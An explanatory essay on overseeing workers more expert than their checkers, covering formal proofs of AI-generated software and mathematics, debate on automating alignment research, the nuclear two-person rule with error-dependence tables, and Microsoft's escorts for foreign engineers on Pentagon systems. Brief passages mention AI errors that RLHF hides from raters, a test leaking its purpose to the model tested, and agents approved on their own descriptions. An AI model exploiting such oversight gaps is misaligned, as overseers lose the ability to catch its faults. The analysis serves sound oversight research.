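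The rule would have been very hard to find by trial and error. Tao counts 1,299 coefficients of the determinant that must all be zero, while a typical polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He also says he lacks a fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step of the construction, but checking the result doesn't require one. Levent Alpöge announced the rule on 20 July and credited the AI system Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day.

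This was a certificate in the strict sense, and it existed only because the conjecture was false. Had the conjecture been true, no list of numbers could have shown that, and mathematicians would have needed a proof. Proofs can be very long, but a program called a proof assistant can check each step against fixed logical rules. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof and whatever their motives, so this check is just as reliable when the author is far more competent than the overseer.

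A more practical use of proofs is checking software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. These libraries already had "fuzz tests", which run them on many varied inputs to see whether they crash. The proofs cover every input up to a set size, not only the ones someone has tried.

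The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian-language news site OpenNET. That is about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, far more than any human reviewer could read. While writing the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

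### Whether the right statement was proved

A proof assistant can verify a statement, but it can't check whether that was the statement anyone wanted. The ball test has the same limitation. If one ball has a small scratch, the worker can pass every round with two red balls, because the test shows only that he can tell them apart.

The libraries' proofs also cover less than "this software is secure" might suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. The proofs show that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that misread every date could still pass unless an internal check tested the dates.

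*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) breaks this problem into stages. The proof assistant may accept a proof that has nothing to do with the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. Even if the proof uses the specification, the specification may not capture what people wanted. For example, it might require only that the output satisfy a condition that is true of every number, so the program would pass whatever it did. An automatic test can catch some proofs that ignore the specification, but someone who knows what the program is for has to judge the specification itself.

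Experts also get specifications wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) examines a cryptography library made by Cryspen, a company with which Symbolic Software has been in a public dispute. It reports that Cryspen's formal specification of an official encryption standard computed a different function from the standard, starting with its first version in August 2024. The proof that the code matched the specification was marked as assumed, so no program had checked it, although a status page listed that part as verified. Even a complete proof would only have shown that the code computed the wrong function.

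In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen says that users of an earlier verified library still have to trust the proof framework, the compilers that turn source code into a running program, and any unverified code the library depends on.

How much this matters depends on how long the statement is. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Claude's proof of it has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), but a reader who trusts the proof assistant needs to check only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. A specification for a payroll system could run to hundreds of pages, with disputed rules on many of them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing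 specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but these examples support their argument.

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is easier than producing it in almost every field. A spectator can see who won a game she couldn't play, and a shopper can compare phones she couldn't build. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. If evaluation is easier than production there too, people could hand much of it to AI systems and check the results.

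In 2023, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, used a comedy sketch to illustrate his objection. A client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert says this is impossible, while his colleagues assure her he can do it. She doesn't know enough geometry to tell who is right, or to see that she has asked for the wrong thing. Wentworth thinks someone who hands alignment research to an AI system without understanding the subject is in the same position. The client could hire a second expert to check the first, but then she would have to judge the second expert's checks.

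In the discussion that followed, a commenter replied that the client can check the work by looking at a drawing, saying what she doesn't like and asking for another. The commenter accepted that alignment research has no equivalent check, because bad solutions can look convincing. Leike's games and phones are also cases where someone without expertise can see much of the result, although a shopper can't see how a phone's battery will behave in three years.

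Wentworth had also argued that checking a solution isn't easier in general than producing one, and that people think it is because of problems in NP, which computer scientists define by how easy their solutions are to check. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will.

This example also suggests that an overseer who can't check every program can refuse any that comes without a proof that it stops. The worker then has to choose a program for which he can supply one. The proof is the economists' "hard" information again, and it protects her even from a dishonest worker. She will turn away some good programs, but that may be acceptable if a bad one could do serious harm. Evaluation is easier than generation when the overseer can insist on work in a form she can check, but she also has to know what to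 ask for, and Wentworth's client doesn't.

### Tasks without a clear test

For some work, nobody knows how to write down the requirements to check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system, are ones where reasonable experts may disagree.

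Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is consistently wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Science often recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error in the argument that it was safe.

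They also expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones, partly because RLHF favours faults that raters overlook. Some errors may also be too strange for a reviewer to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. These problems can arise even when the AI system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

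Debate may help less here. Irving, one of its inventors, co-wrote the paper, which points out that current methods assume a person can judge each smaller question correctly. When the main question is fuzzy, some of the smaller ones will be too. One might be how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about a model that wasn't. Breaking up the problem still helps if people judge the pieces better than the whole, but the paper treats this as an open question.

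The judge then has to combine the pieces. In a deductive argument this is simple, because if every step holds, so does the conclusion. But evidence about an AI system's safety is probabilistic, and the pieces may not be independent. Ten papers might each suggest that a new model has no hidden aims. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong, and a judge who counted them as ten separate checks would be far too confident.

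## The nuclear two-person rule and what it asks of the second person

The United States' two-person rule, officially the "two-person concept", requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone could touch a nuclear weapon, so that each can stop the other from making a mistake or committing sabotage. Each person is both worker and overseer, and unlike the permit engineer in New Orleans, both must know the job.

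### What the rule requires

The U.S. Air Force, which keeps nuclear bombers and missiles, marks off "no-lone zones" where nobody may work alone. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required both members of a pair to pass a reliability screening and safety training, and to be able to spot a wrong or unauthorised step promptly. Two people with only interim certification could not form a pair. Someone without these qualifications could enter for a specific task only if a qualified pair escorted them. The escorts, too, were supposed to be able to recognise a wrong step, which is a useful standard for judging Microsoft's digital escorts.

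The Energy Department is responsible for assembling and dismantling the weapons. Its current order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), dated 5 August 2026, sets five requirements for each person. They must be certified under a programme that screens staff for reliability and for physical and mental fitness. They must have permission to enter the area, know its safety and security rules, and have "technical knowledge of the task being performed". They must also be where they can detect "incorrect or unauthorized acts" and respond to them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Manual* (2009) set the same five requirements, and an older order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, already included technical knowledge.

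The pair can work in two ways. In zone coverage, both people are in the area and meet the five demands. Person-to-person coverage is stricter, and the department requires it when a weapon is especially vulnerable to a mistake or to sabotage. Under this coverage, nobody may be alone within about six feet of the weapon, and both people must watch every operation and are responsible for its safety.

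In missile silos, the hardware helps enforce the rule. A Titan II missile would launch only if two people turned two keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both, according to Eric Schlosser, quoted in *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018). An officer can prevent a launch by doing nothing, so the second person's job is easier than in weapons assembly, where a technician must act to stop his partner's mistake. In ordinary sign-off, the work also waits for the overseer, but a passive overseer will sign if that is the easiest way to get through the day's files.

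### Competence and the written procedure

A technician who couldn't have designed a warhead can still check work on one, because the department has reduced the task to a written procedure. Staff may do only what an approved procedure contains. The organisation that designed the weapon must review and agree to each new procedure, and a separate safety evaluation must precede the work. During person-to-person coverage, someone normally reads a step aloud, and the technicians carry it out and then record that they did. The second person has to know the job well enough to see whether her partner has done the step as read, but she doesn't have to judge whether the step is wise.

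If the pair find the weapon in a condition that no approved procedure covers, they must make it safe and stop, and so must everyone else working in that facility. Before work on the weapon resumes, its designers must write special instructions, and someone certified in nuclear explosive safety must review them. By contrast, a local reviewer with no training in lockdown sleeves approved BP's deep plug.

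The competence gap remains, but it is now between the designers and the pair, and it matters most when someone writes or changes the procedure. If the procedure is wrong, two careful people will carry out the wrong step and agree that they did it correctly. Formal specifications for software have the same weakness.

This limits how far other fields can copy the rule. Something like it could work for an AI agent that restores a database from a fixed list of commands, because a reviewer could compare each command with the list. But people also use AI agents for jobs that have no list, such as finding out why the database failed, and then the reviewer has to understand the problem herself.

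Even a good procedure helps only if people follow it. Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US nuclear regulator as a guide to estimating how often people make mistakes. Their method grew out of work on nuclear weapons at Sandia National Laboratories. At one plant they visited, technicians could lose pay for ignoring the written steps, yet they often had the procedure open to a page that didn't cover what they were doing. The problem eased only after someone rewrote the procedures to cut excess words.

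Swain and Guttmann also estimated that people misuse checklists about half the time, for example by doing several steps and then ticking them all off together. Some reviewers of the draft thought this estimate was optimistic. The Energy Department's sequence of reading, doing and recording makes this shortcut harder, since people have to record each step before reading the next.

### Two checks that fail together

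Suppose two people each make a mistake 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 times. But Swain and Guttmann considered it "most unusual" for a checker's mistakes to be independent of the worker's. If the worker overlooks something because a label is misleading, the same label may well mislead the checker. The tendency of two checks to miss the same faults is called dependence.

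The final version of their handbook, from 1983, has five equations for it, one for each level of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five have the same form. Let *k* be the second person's chance of failing when working independently, and let *d* be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Once the first person has failed, the chance that the second fails too is

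$$d + (1-d)k$$

One way to read the formula is that the second person repeats the first one's mistake with probability *d*, and otherwise works as if alone, failing with probability *k*. High dependence means *d* is one half, so the formula becomes (1 + *k*)/2. If *k* is 0.01, the second person fails 50.5% of the time when the first has failed. Both fail in 0.01 × 0.505 of cases, or about once in 200.

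| Level of dependence | *d* | Chance the second fails if the first has | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

A second person who looks as if she makes the work a hundred times safer may therefore only halve the number of mistakes.

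Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in space and time, and when the people have similar training, status and responsibilities. By that guidance, a nuclear pair should be fairly dependent, because they stand side by side and listen to the same procedure at the same time. Requiring both to have technical knowledge makes each a better checker, but it probably also makes them more alike. Two copies of the same AI model would be an extreme case, because they share all their training.

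Separating the two people would make the second person's check more independent. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes independent verification, a method from the nuclear industry in which someone inspects the result at a different time from the person who did the work. This works for a valve that someone can close again, but it comes too late for an act that can't be undone. The two-person rule therefore requires both people to be in the room, even though this makes the check somewhat less independent.

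The level of dependence also varies with the kind of fault. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a taxpayer who prepares his own return and also has a firm prepare one from his records. The two returns are independent checks on the arithmetic. But if he recorded an expense wrongly and the figure looks believable, the firm will copy his mistake, and comparing the two returns won't reveal it.

The values of *d* in the table are much less certain than they look. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for them. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model of how one failure changes the circumstances of the next action, but Yang and Park say the field still relies on the old equations.

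Their own first estimates of *d* come from students who ran a simulated reactor start-up. For eight pairs of actions, *d* ranged from about 0.2 to 1, all above the handbook's "moderate" level. But each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed. The results suggest that mistakes cluster, but because the same student performed both actions, they don't measure how often one person misses another's mistakes.

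### How the second person stops checking

Swain and Guttmann also estimated how often a checker misses a mistake, depending on what she does:

| What the checker does | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|
| Takes her own measurements | 1% |
| Makes a special, one-off check | 5% |
| Makes a routine check with a checklist | 10% |
| Makes a routine check without written material | 20% |
| Reads the steps aloud while a partner does them | about 50% |

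They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production. The order of the rows is therefore more believable than the exact figures. A checker who has to produce her own number can't simply agree with her partner.

The procedure in the last row is uncomfortably similar to the Energy Department's read-aloud process. The department's rule is stricter, because both people must watch every operation and a third person sometimes does the reading, but the handbook's figures don't show how much these differences help.

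In one of their stories, a check turns into ritual approval. At an assembly plant, an inspector was supposed to look up how tightly a part should be fastened, then watch over the assembler's shoulder as he tightened it with a wrench that had a meter. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler for the figure. The assembler told him, then tightened the part while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. In theory, this check should have caught nine mistakes out of ten, but if the assembler had the wrong figure in mind, it would have caught none.

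Supervisors are less likely to check good workers. Swain and Guttmann estimated that an operator fails to carry out a single spoken instruction 1 time in 1,000. Because failures are so rare, supervisors seldom check, and when an operator does forget, the supervisor will wrongly believe the job is done an estimated 90% of the time. Aghion and Tirole's overseer also seldom checks when her worker is excellent.

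Nearly four decades after the draft handbook, Watson and Sides found similar habits at a British nuclear operator. Two-person checks there had become superficial and routine. Some staff relied on the other person to spot errors, and people checking the work of someone senior might not raise a concern. Watson and Sides also note that industries trust such checks despite a lack of evidence that they work, and the same is true of double checks of medicines in hospitals.

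### Whether more people can mean less safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways. The first is common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The second is social shirking, in which each guard leaves the work to the others. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan later turned Sagan's account into a computer simulation in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of the three.

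Swain and Guttmann called it a misconception that workers who know someone will check them become so careless that the plant would be better off without the checker. They knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied.

By their equations, if two people's mistakes are independent, each would have to go from failing 1% of the time to failing 10% of the time before the pair did no better than one careful person. If the mistakes are highly dependent, going from 1% to just under 2% would be enough. So whether shirking can cancel out the benefit of a second person depends heavily on how dependent the two people's mistakes are, which nobody has measured well. Watson and Sides say that in some cases one person alone does better.

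Extra guards can also bring in the danger they are meant to prevent, because any of them might be disloyal. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each guard, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one traitor. The two-person rule partly addresses this by keeping a disloyal person from being alone with a weapon, but it doesn't stop two people who are working together. Screening makes such a pair less likely, but multiplying each person's chance of being disloyal would understate the risk, because conspirators don't meet at random.

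### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. None of the missiles should have carried a nuclear warhead, but six did. The Air Force's investigation found that staff had skipped or cut short the required checks at several stages, from the storage area to the aircraft. A member of the bomber's crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the unarmed ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight and flew south the next day. Nobody knew that six nuclear weapons were missing for about a day and a half, until ground staff at Barksdale noticed the warheads hours after the bomber landed.

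Telling an armed missile from an unarmed one was a routine inspection, and the people responsible were trained to do it, so there was no great competence gap. But each crew had reason to assume that the one before had done its job, so the later checks depended on the first. Anyone who judged the system by its number of checks would have thought it far safer than it was.

Because the crews believed the missiles were unarmed, they also didn't apply other protections for nuclear weapons, and the bomber stood without the special guard that such weapons require. The two-person rule can't protect a weapon that people have mistaken for something else. The Energy Department's order addresses this risk separately by requiring permanent marks that distinguish real nuclear explosives from look-alikes and generally forbidding staff to store or move the two together.

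### Why the catch rate is unknown

A flight like the one from Minot leads to an investigation, but there may be nothing to investigate when a technician says "not that one" and her partner puts down the tool. The Air Force told its pairs to report deviations, but colleagues can correct a small slip without telling anyone. Swain and Guttmann observed the same thing with valves in nuclear plants, where people usually hear about a mistake only if it has serious consequences, and rarely if someone catches it in time.

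Under the Air Force's 2013 instruction, a violation occurs when someone alone in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they do anything. This is a sensible way to enforce the rule because violations can be addressed before any harm occurs. But the number of violations doesn't measure how many faults pairs stopped when they followed the rule.

The evidence is even thinner for sabotage. A clean record could mean that the rule stops saboteurs or deters them, that screening keeps them out, or that hardly anyone has ever wanted to commit sabotage. If there had been three attempts and the rule had only a 50% chance of stopping each one, the record would still be clean one time in eight.

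An instructor could measure part of this by making deliberate mistakes on one of the Energy Department's realistic mock training weapons and counting how many the second person noticed. She would probably be more alert than usual, though, because she would know it was an exercise. No exercise could show how many people never attempted sabotage because someone else was always in the room.

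## Microsoft's digital escorts and the foreign engineers they supervised

Microsoft used "digital escorts" to supervise its engineers abroad, including some in China, when they worked on the Pentagon's cloud computing systems. The escorts were Americans with security clearances, but they often couldn't recognise a wrong step, an ability the Air Force required of anyone escorting an unqualified person into a nuclear no-lone zone. ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025, after it had been running for nearly a decade.

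ProPublica's account of the daily work relies heavily on one escort who spoke anonymously. But Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said on the record that an escort would not recognise a malicious script with a harmless name.

### A citizenship rule and a cheap way to meet it

The Defense Department lets only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents work with its most sensitive data. This rule was awkward for Microsoft when the government began moving to the cloud, because much of the company's workforce was in India, China and the European Union. The data that escorts handled was unclassified, but some of it directly supported military operations.

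Indy Crowley, who negotiated with federal officials for Microsoft, told ProPublica that the Defense Department raised the idea of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. He considered this a nonstarter because the extra labour would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. He called hiring escorts "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he helped develop the escort idea, added that it let the company "go to market faster".

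Crowley also argued that foreign engineers added little risk. He said he once asked an official at FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, whether only US citizens had worked on the code in another supplier's product, and the official couldn't say for certain. His complaint about consistency is fair, but a customer can test a finished product before installing it, whereas a maintenance command can change a live system as soon as someone enters it.

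Some people objected early on. A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica that they had opposed the plan as too risky. In about 2016, Microsoft turned to contacts at the defence company Lockheed Martin to hire escorts. A project manager there doubted that the fairly low pay would attract people with the "right eyes" for the job.

### From ticket to command

When a Microsoft cloud product needed technical support, an engineer in a country such as China filed an online ticket to take on the work. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a Teams call. The engineer might briefly describe the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, before sending the escort the commands. The escort copied and pasted them into the federal system with little inspection.

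The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's IT, described the same session differently, saying that the foreign experts only offered "guidance and recommendations" to authorised administrators, who performed the tasks. By this account, the escort did the work on the engineer's advice, but in practice the engineer was the worker and the escort was an overseer who also did the typing.

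Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied escorts, advertised the job in January 2025. The pay ranged from $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica's podcast on the case. Applicants needed a "secret" security clearance, but the advertisement listed specific technical skills as "highly preferred" and "nice to have". Many escorts had recently left the military, where they had obtained a clearance.

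Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Even 900 a month would be 18 per escort, or less than one per working day, although escorts also supervised engineers in other countries. The escorts may therefore have had enough time, unlike the permit engineer in New Orleans, but more time would not have helped them judge commands they didn't understand.

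### What an escort could notice

Erickson described the escorts as "somewhat technically proficient" and said they were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information, whether by accident or on purpose. Someone with little coding experience can do much of this, because recognising a list of customers' names and addresses takes no technical skill.

It is hard for an escort to judge what a command will do. The engineer might say that a script repairs a server, and the script might have a matching name, but to confirm it the escort would have to read the code and know the system it runs on. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," the anonymous escort told ProPublica. Someone who approves an AI agent's commands based on the agent's own description is in much the same position.

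An escort could therefore be a real check on an engineer who opened the wrong file, but only a nominal one on a harmful command with a plausible description. Escorts could see the commands and had the authority to refuse them. Erickson said that an escort who suspected malicious activity would end the session and file an incident report. But the escorts mostly lacked the skill to recognize when a command was suspicious.

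The escort who spoke to ProPublica said the work was too varied for escorts to pick up that skill on the job. Escorts would also have had almost no chance to learn from real attacks, and they would have learned from experience only that pasting in the commands nearly always turned out fine. If the team handled 300 sessions a month with engineers in China and one session in 10,000 was malicious, the team would meet a malicious session about once every three years, and any one escort would meet one about once in 140 years.

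Even an escort skilled enough to stop every bad command couldn't have prevented foreign engineers from learning details of the federal cloud that a hacker could use. The engineers had to learn how the system worked in order to repair it. David Mihelcic, formerly DISA's chief technology officer, called any visibility into the Defense Department's network a "huge risk".

### The safeguards behind the escort

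Microsoft said escorts were one of several protections. Its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems. Escorts had training in protecting sensitive data, preventing harm and using the specific commands their work required. An internal review called "Lockbox" checked whether a request was safe, automated reviews looked for vulnerabilities in code, and audit logs recorded activity on the system. Nair concluded that the remaining risk was "minimal".

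The claim about direct access is accurate, but it provides little assurance if the escort pastes in whatever the engineer sends. Insight Global said it made sure escorts had the technical skills for the job, but one of its escorts said the training didn't come close to closing the skills gap.

Lockbox could have been the most valuable protection, because its reviewer, a Microsoft employee in the United States, may have had the skill that the escort lacked. But Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer read the actual commands or only a description of the job. If the reviewer and the escort both relied on the engineer's description, one plausible lie would have got past both.

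Erickson also said that engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. If so, this protection had an advantage over the others, because limiting what a command can affect works even if nobody understands the command.

The logs gave Microsoft and the government a second chance to find a fault, because someone far more expert than the escort could study them later, without an engineer waiting on the line. Erickson said that an escort couldn't stop foreign developers from doing bad things, but that the arrangement provided "a recording and a witness".

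However, a log can't prevent a harmful change, because people read it only afterward. The anonymous escort was sure that if an update let an outsider into the network, someone would eventually discover it, but had "no idea" whether this would happen before any damage was done. Administrators can often reverse a bad setting but can't get stolen data back. Logs are also useful only if a competent person or program examines them, and if a log records only a script's name, an expert can't tell from it what the script did any more than the escort could.

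Logs can also deter people who fear being identified, but they probably work less well on someone acting under government orders. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. An engineer who received such a request might worry more about refusing it than about being identified in Microsoft's logs.

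### The requirement for "technically qualified" escorts

Federal guidance already called for more technically skilled escorts than Microsoft's. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the government, says that cleared and "technically qualified" staff must escort uncleared maintenance workers. FedRAMP's *Maintenance*, which reproduces the current text, also tells organisations to choose supervisors with the "technical competence" to oversee the work.

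The second part of the same rule is easier to enforce. It requires someone to wipe the system's temporary memory and remove or disconnect its permanent storage before maintenance starts. A visiting technician would then find little to steal, even if the escort knew nothing about computers. Engineers can't do this when they repair a running cloud service, because the service needs its data. The rule allows alternatives in such cases, and FedRAMP's Class C baseline, one of its sets of security requirements, includes only the part about escorts. So the move to the cloud removed a protection that didn't depend on the escort's skill and made that skill more important.

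Yet the job advertisement treated clearance as essential and technical skill as optional. Clearance is easier to enforce because a recruiter can look it up, while somebody has to judge whether a candidate has the skill to supervise work that nobody has described yet. The Energy Department requires people who work on nuclear weapons to be both reliable and technically knowledgeable, but Microsoft's contractors hired mainly for reliability, much as the Red Army chose its political commissars for loyalty.

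### What the Pentagon had approved

Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government and that the government had approved them. When ProPublica asked DISA about this, a spokesman contacted more than three dozen people at the agency and said that "literally no one seems to know anything about this."

Both sides had some basis for what they said. Cloud companies must regularly submit security plans for federal officials to review, and ProPublica obtained the one that Microsoft gave DISA in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, Microsoft explained in a few paragraphs that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" who needed access. DISA accepted the plan, which didn't mention China, foreign engineers, or the possibility that the escorts worked for a staffing company.

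A reader could easily have taken "non-screened personnel" to mean new employees in Seattle whose background checks weren't finished. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". DISA's reviewers lacked information that any escort could have given them. But they had the phrase in front of them and could have asked who the non-screened personnel were without knowing anything about cloud computing.

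Microsoft hired and paid an outside assessor, Kratos, to assess its compliance, as the federal process requires. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that the government approved "what we paid Kratos to tell the government to approve". Kratos vehemently denied this and said that an independent industry body had audited its impartiality.

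Warnings from insiders also reached no one who would act on them. The anonymous escort repeatedly told Microsoft about the skills gap over several years, and the company thanked them each time. In 2024 a former Insight Global contractor, Tom Schiller, complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people connected with the company, then closed the case and referred it to DISA's management.

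### Fewer foreign engineers and better escorts

Microsoft and the Defense Department responded much faster once the story was public. According to ProPublica, Microsoft announced three days after the story was published that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud. On the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems.

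Senators asked for further action. Shaheen (2025) questioned whether the department was fully applying existing laws on buying technology. Cotton (2025) wanted to bar foreigners from the department's systems "regardless of whether a U.S. citizen is supervising", which implies that no escort could make the arrangement safe.

In August Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust". According to ProPublica, this was milder than a cure notice, which can lead to termination of a contract. He also ordered an outside audit of the code that Chinese engineers had submitted, and a separate investigation into whether any of them had harmed the Defense Department's systems. The department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems* records his view that the programme exposed the department to unacceptable risk even though Microsoft had designed it to comply with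 contracting rules.

New security requirements followed in September. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on the department's cloud systems, and their escorts "must be technically qualified" in the specific code, system or technology, ProPublica reported. Companies must also log the identities and countries of origin of the escort and the engineer, with details of the commands executed and the settings changed. Recording the settings is useful because it shows a command's effect as well as its name.

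Companies that follow the qualification rule strictly may lose much of the saving that made escorts attractive. An American who knows the code well enough to supervise every step could do some of the work herself, and Microsoft had said hiring enough such people would cost too much. She might still be worth having as an escort if checking a repair takes less knowledge than deciding which repair is needed. But "technically qualified" was already in the federal guidance when contractors were hiring people for their clearances, so the new rule will change little unless someone tests the escorts.

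In December 2025 President Trump signed a defence bill that requires Hegseth to keep people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud, ProPublica reported. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a summary for government contractors, identifies the ban as section 1692. An earlier proposal by a House member, Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), defined indirect access broadly enough to include receiving information about a system's configuration, security controls or access logs. Under that definition an engineer would break the law by learning how the system works, even with a good escort.

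The ban is meant to make it less likely that the worker intends harm, while the rule on qualifications should help escorts catch more faults of every kind. Nationality is a crude guide to intentions and has no bearing on honest mistakes. An engineer in Ireland can delete the wrong database as easily as one in China, and an escort who can't understand the command will paste it in either way. Microsoft said it assumes that anyone with access to live systems can pose a risk, wherever they work.

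The Pentagon did not stick to Hegseth's "never". In August 2025 it said that using other foreign engineers under escort "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country, and that they would have "view-only" access. Officially, Microsoft's engineers in China had no hands-on access either. If an engineer can look at the system and tell an escort what to type, "view-only" could describe the old arrangement almost exactly.

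### The missing catch rate

No public evidence shows how many faults the escorts caught or missed. Neither Microsoft nor Insight Global has published how many sessions escorts stopped or how many harmful commands got through. ProPublica found no proof that a supervised engineer had ever attacked a government system. That is only mildly reassuring, because an attack the escort missed might have gone unnoticed by everyone else.

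The official inquiries haven't settled the matter. In December 2025 the Pentagon didn't respond when ProPublica asked about their status, and it later said it couldn't comment on whether its investigation had found anything. The new law required Hegseth to brief the congressional defence committees by 1 June 2026 and then once a year for three years, with updates on security incidents and on how well the controls work. Those briefings could contain better evidence, but they are for the committees, and the Pentagon has published no catch rate.

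Microsoft could have measured how often escorts caught falsely described commands by planting some on a copy of the system that held no real data. It could then have repeated the test with qualified engineers as escorts to see how much their extra skill helped. Neither Microsoft nor the Pentagon has published results from any such test.

### GCC High and the reviewers who saw the problem

Capable reviewers may not be enough either. GCC High is Microsoft's version of Office 365 for sensitive government work. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, describe how FedRAMP spent almost five years reviewing it, never obtained the evidence it wanted, and authorised it anyway.

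The Justice Department had approved GCC High for its own use by early 2020, after an assessor paid by Microsoft evaluated it. FedRAMP's review began that April. Its reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data travels between servers and where the system encrypts it. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

Microsoft said the request was too challenging, so the reviewers offered to start with one service, the email platform Exchange Online. After several months, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where along its path the data was encrypted or decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft sent back never had enough detail. "We never got past Exchange," one former reviewer said.

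John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, blamed the missing diagrams on the lack of an official standard for them, though he conceded that the company was "maybe incompetent in how we drew drawings". But two people who had helped build Microsoft's cloud services for federal customers said that the services were built on decades-old code, so the company's own engineers had struggled to map them. If so, the missing diagrams were a warning, because a company that can't trace its customers' data will have trouble showing that the data is always encrypted.

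The reviewers were skilled enough to know which question mattered, and they insisted on evidence in a form they could check. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors hired by Microsoft, privately admitted that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment either. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

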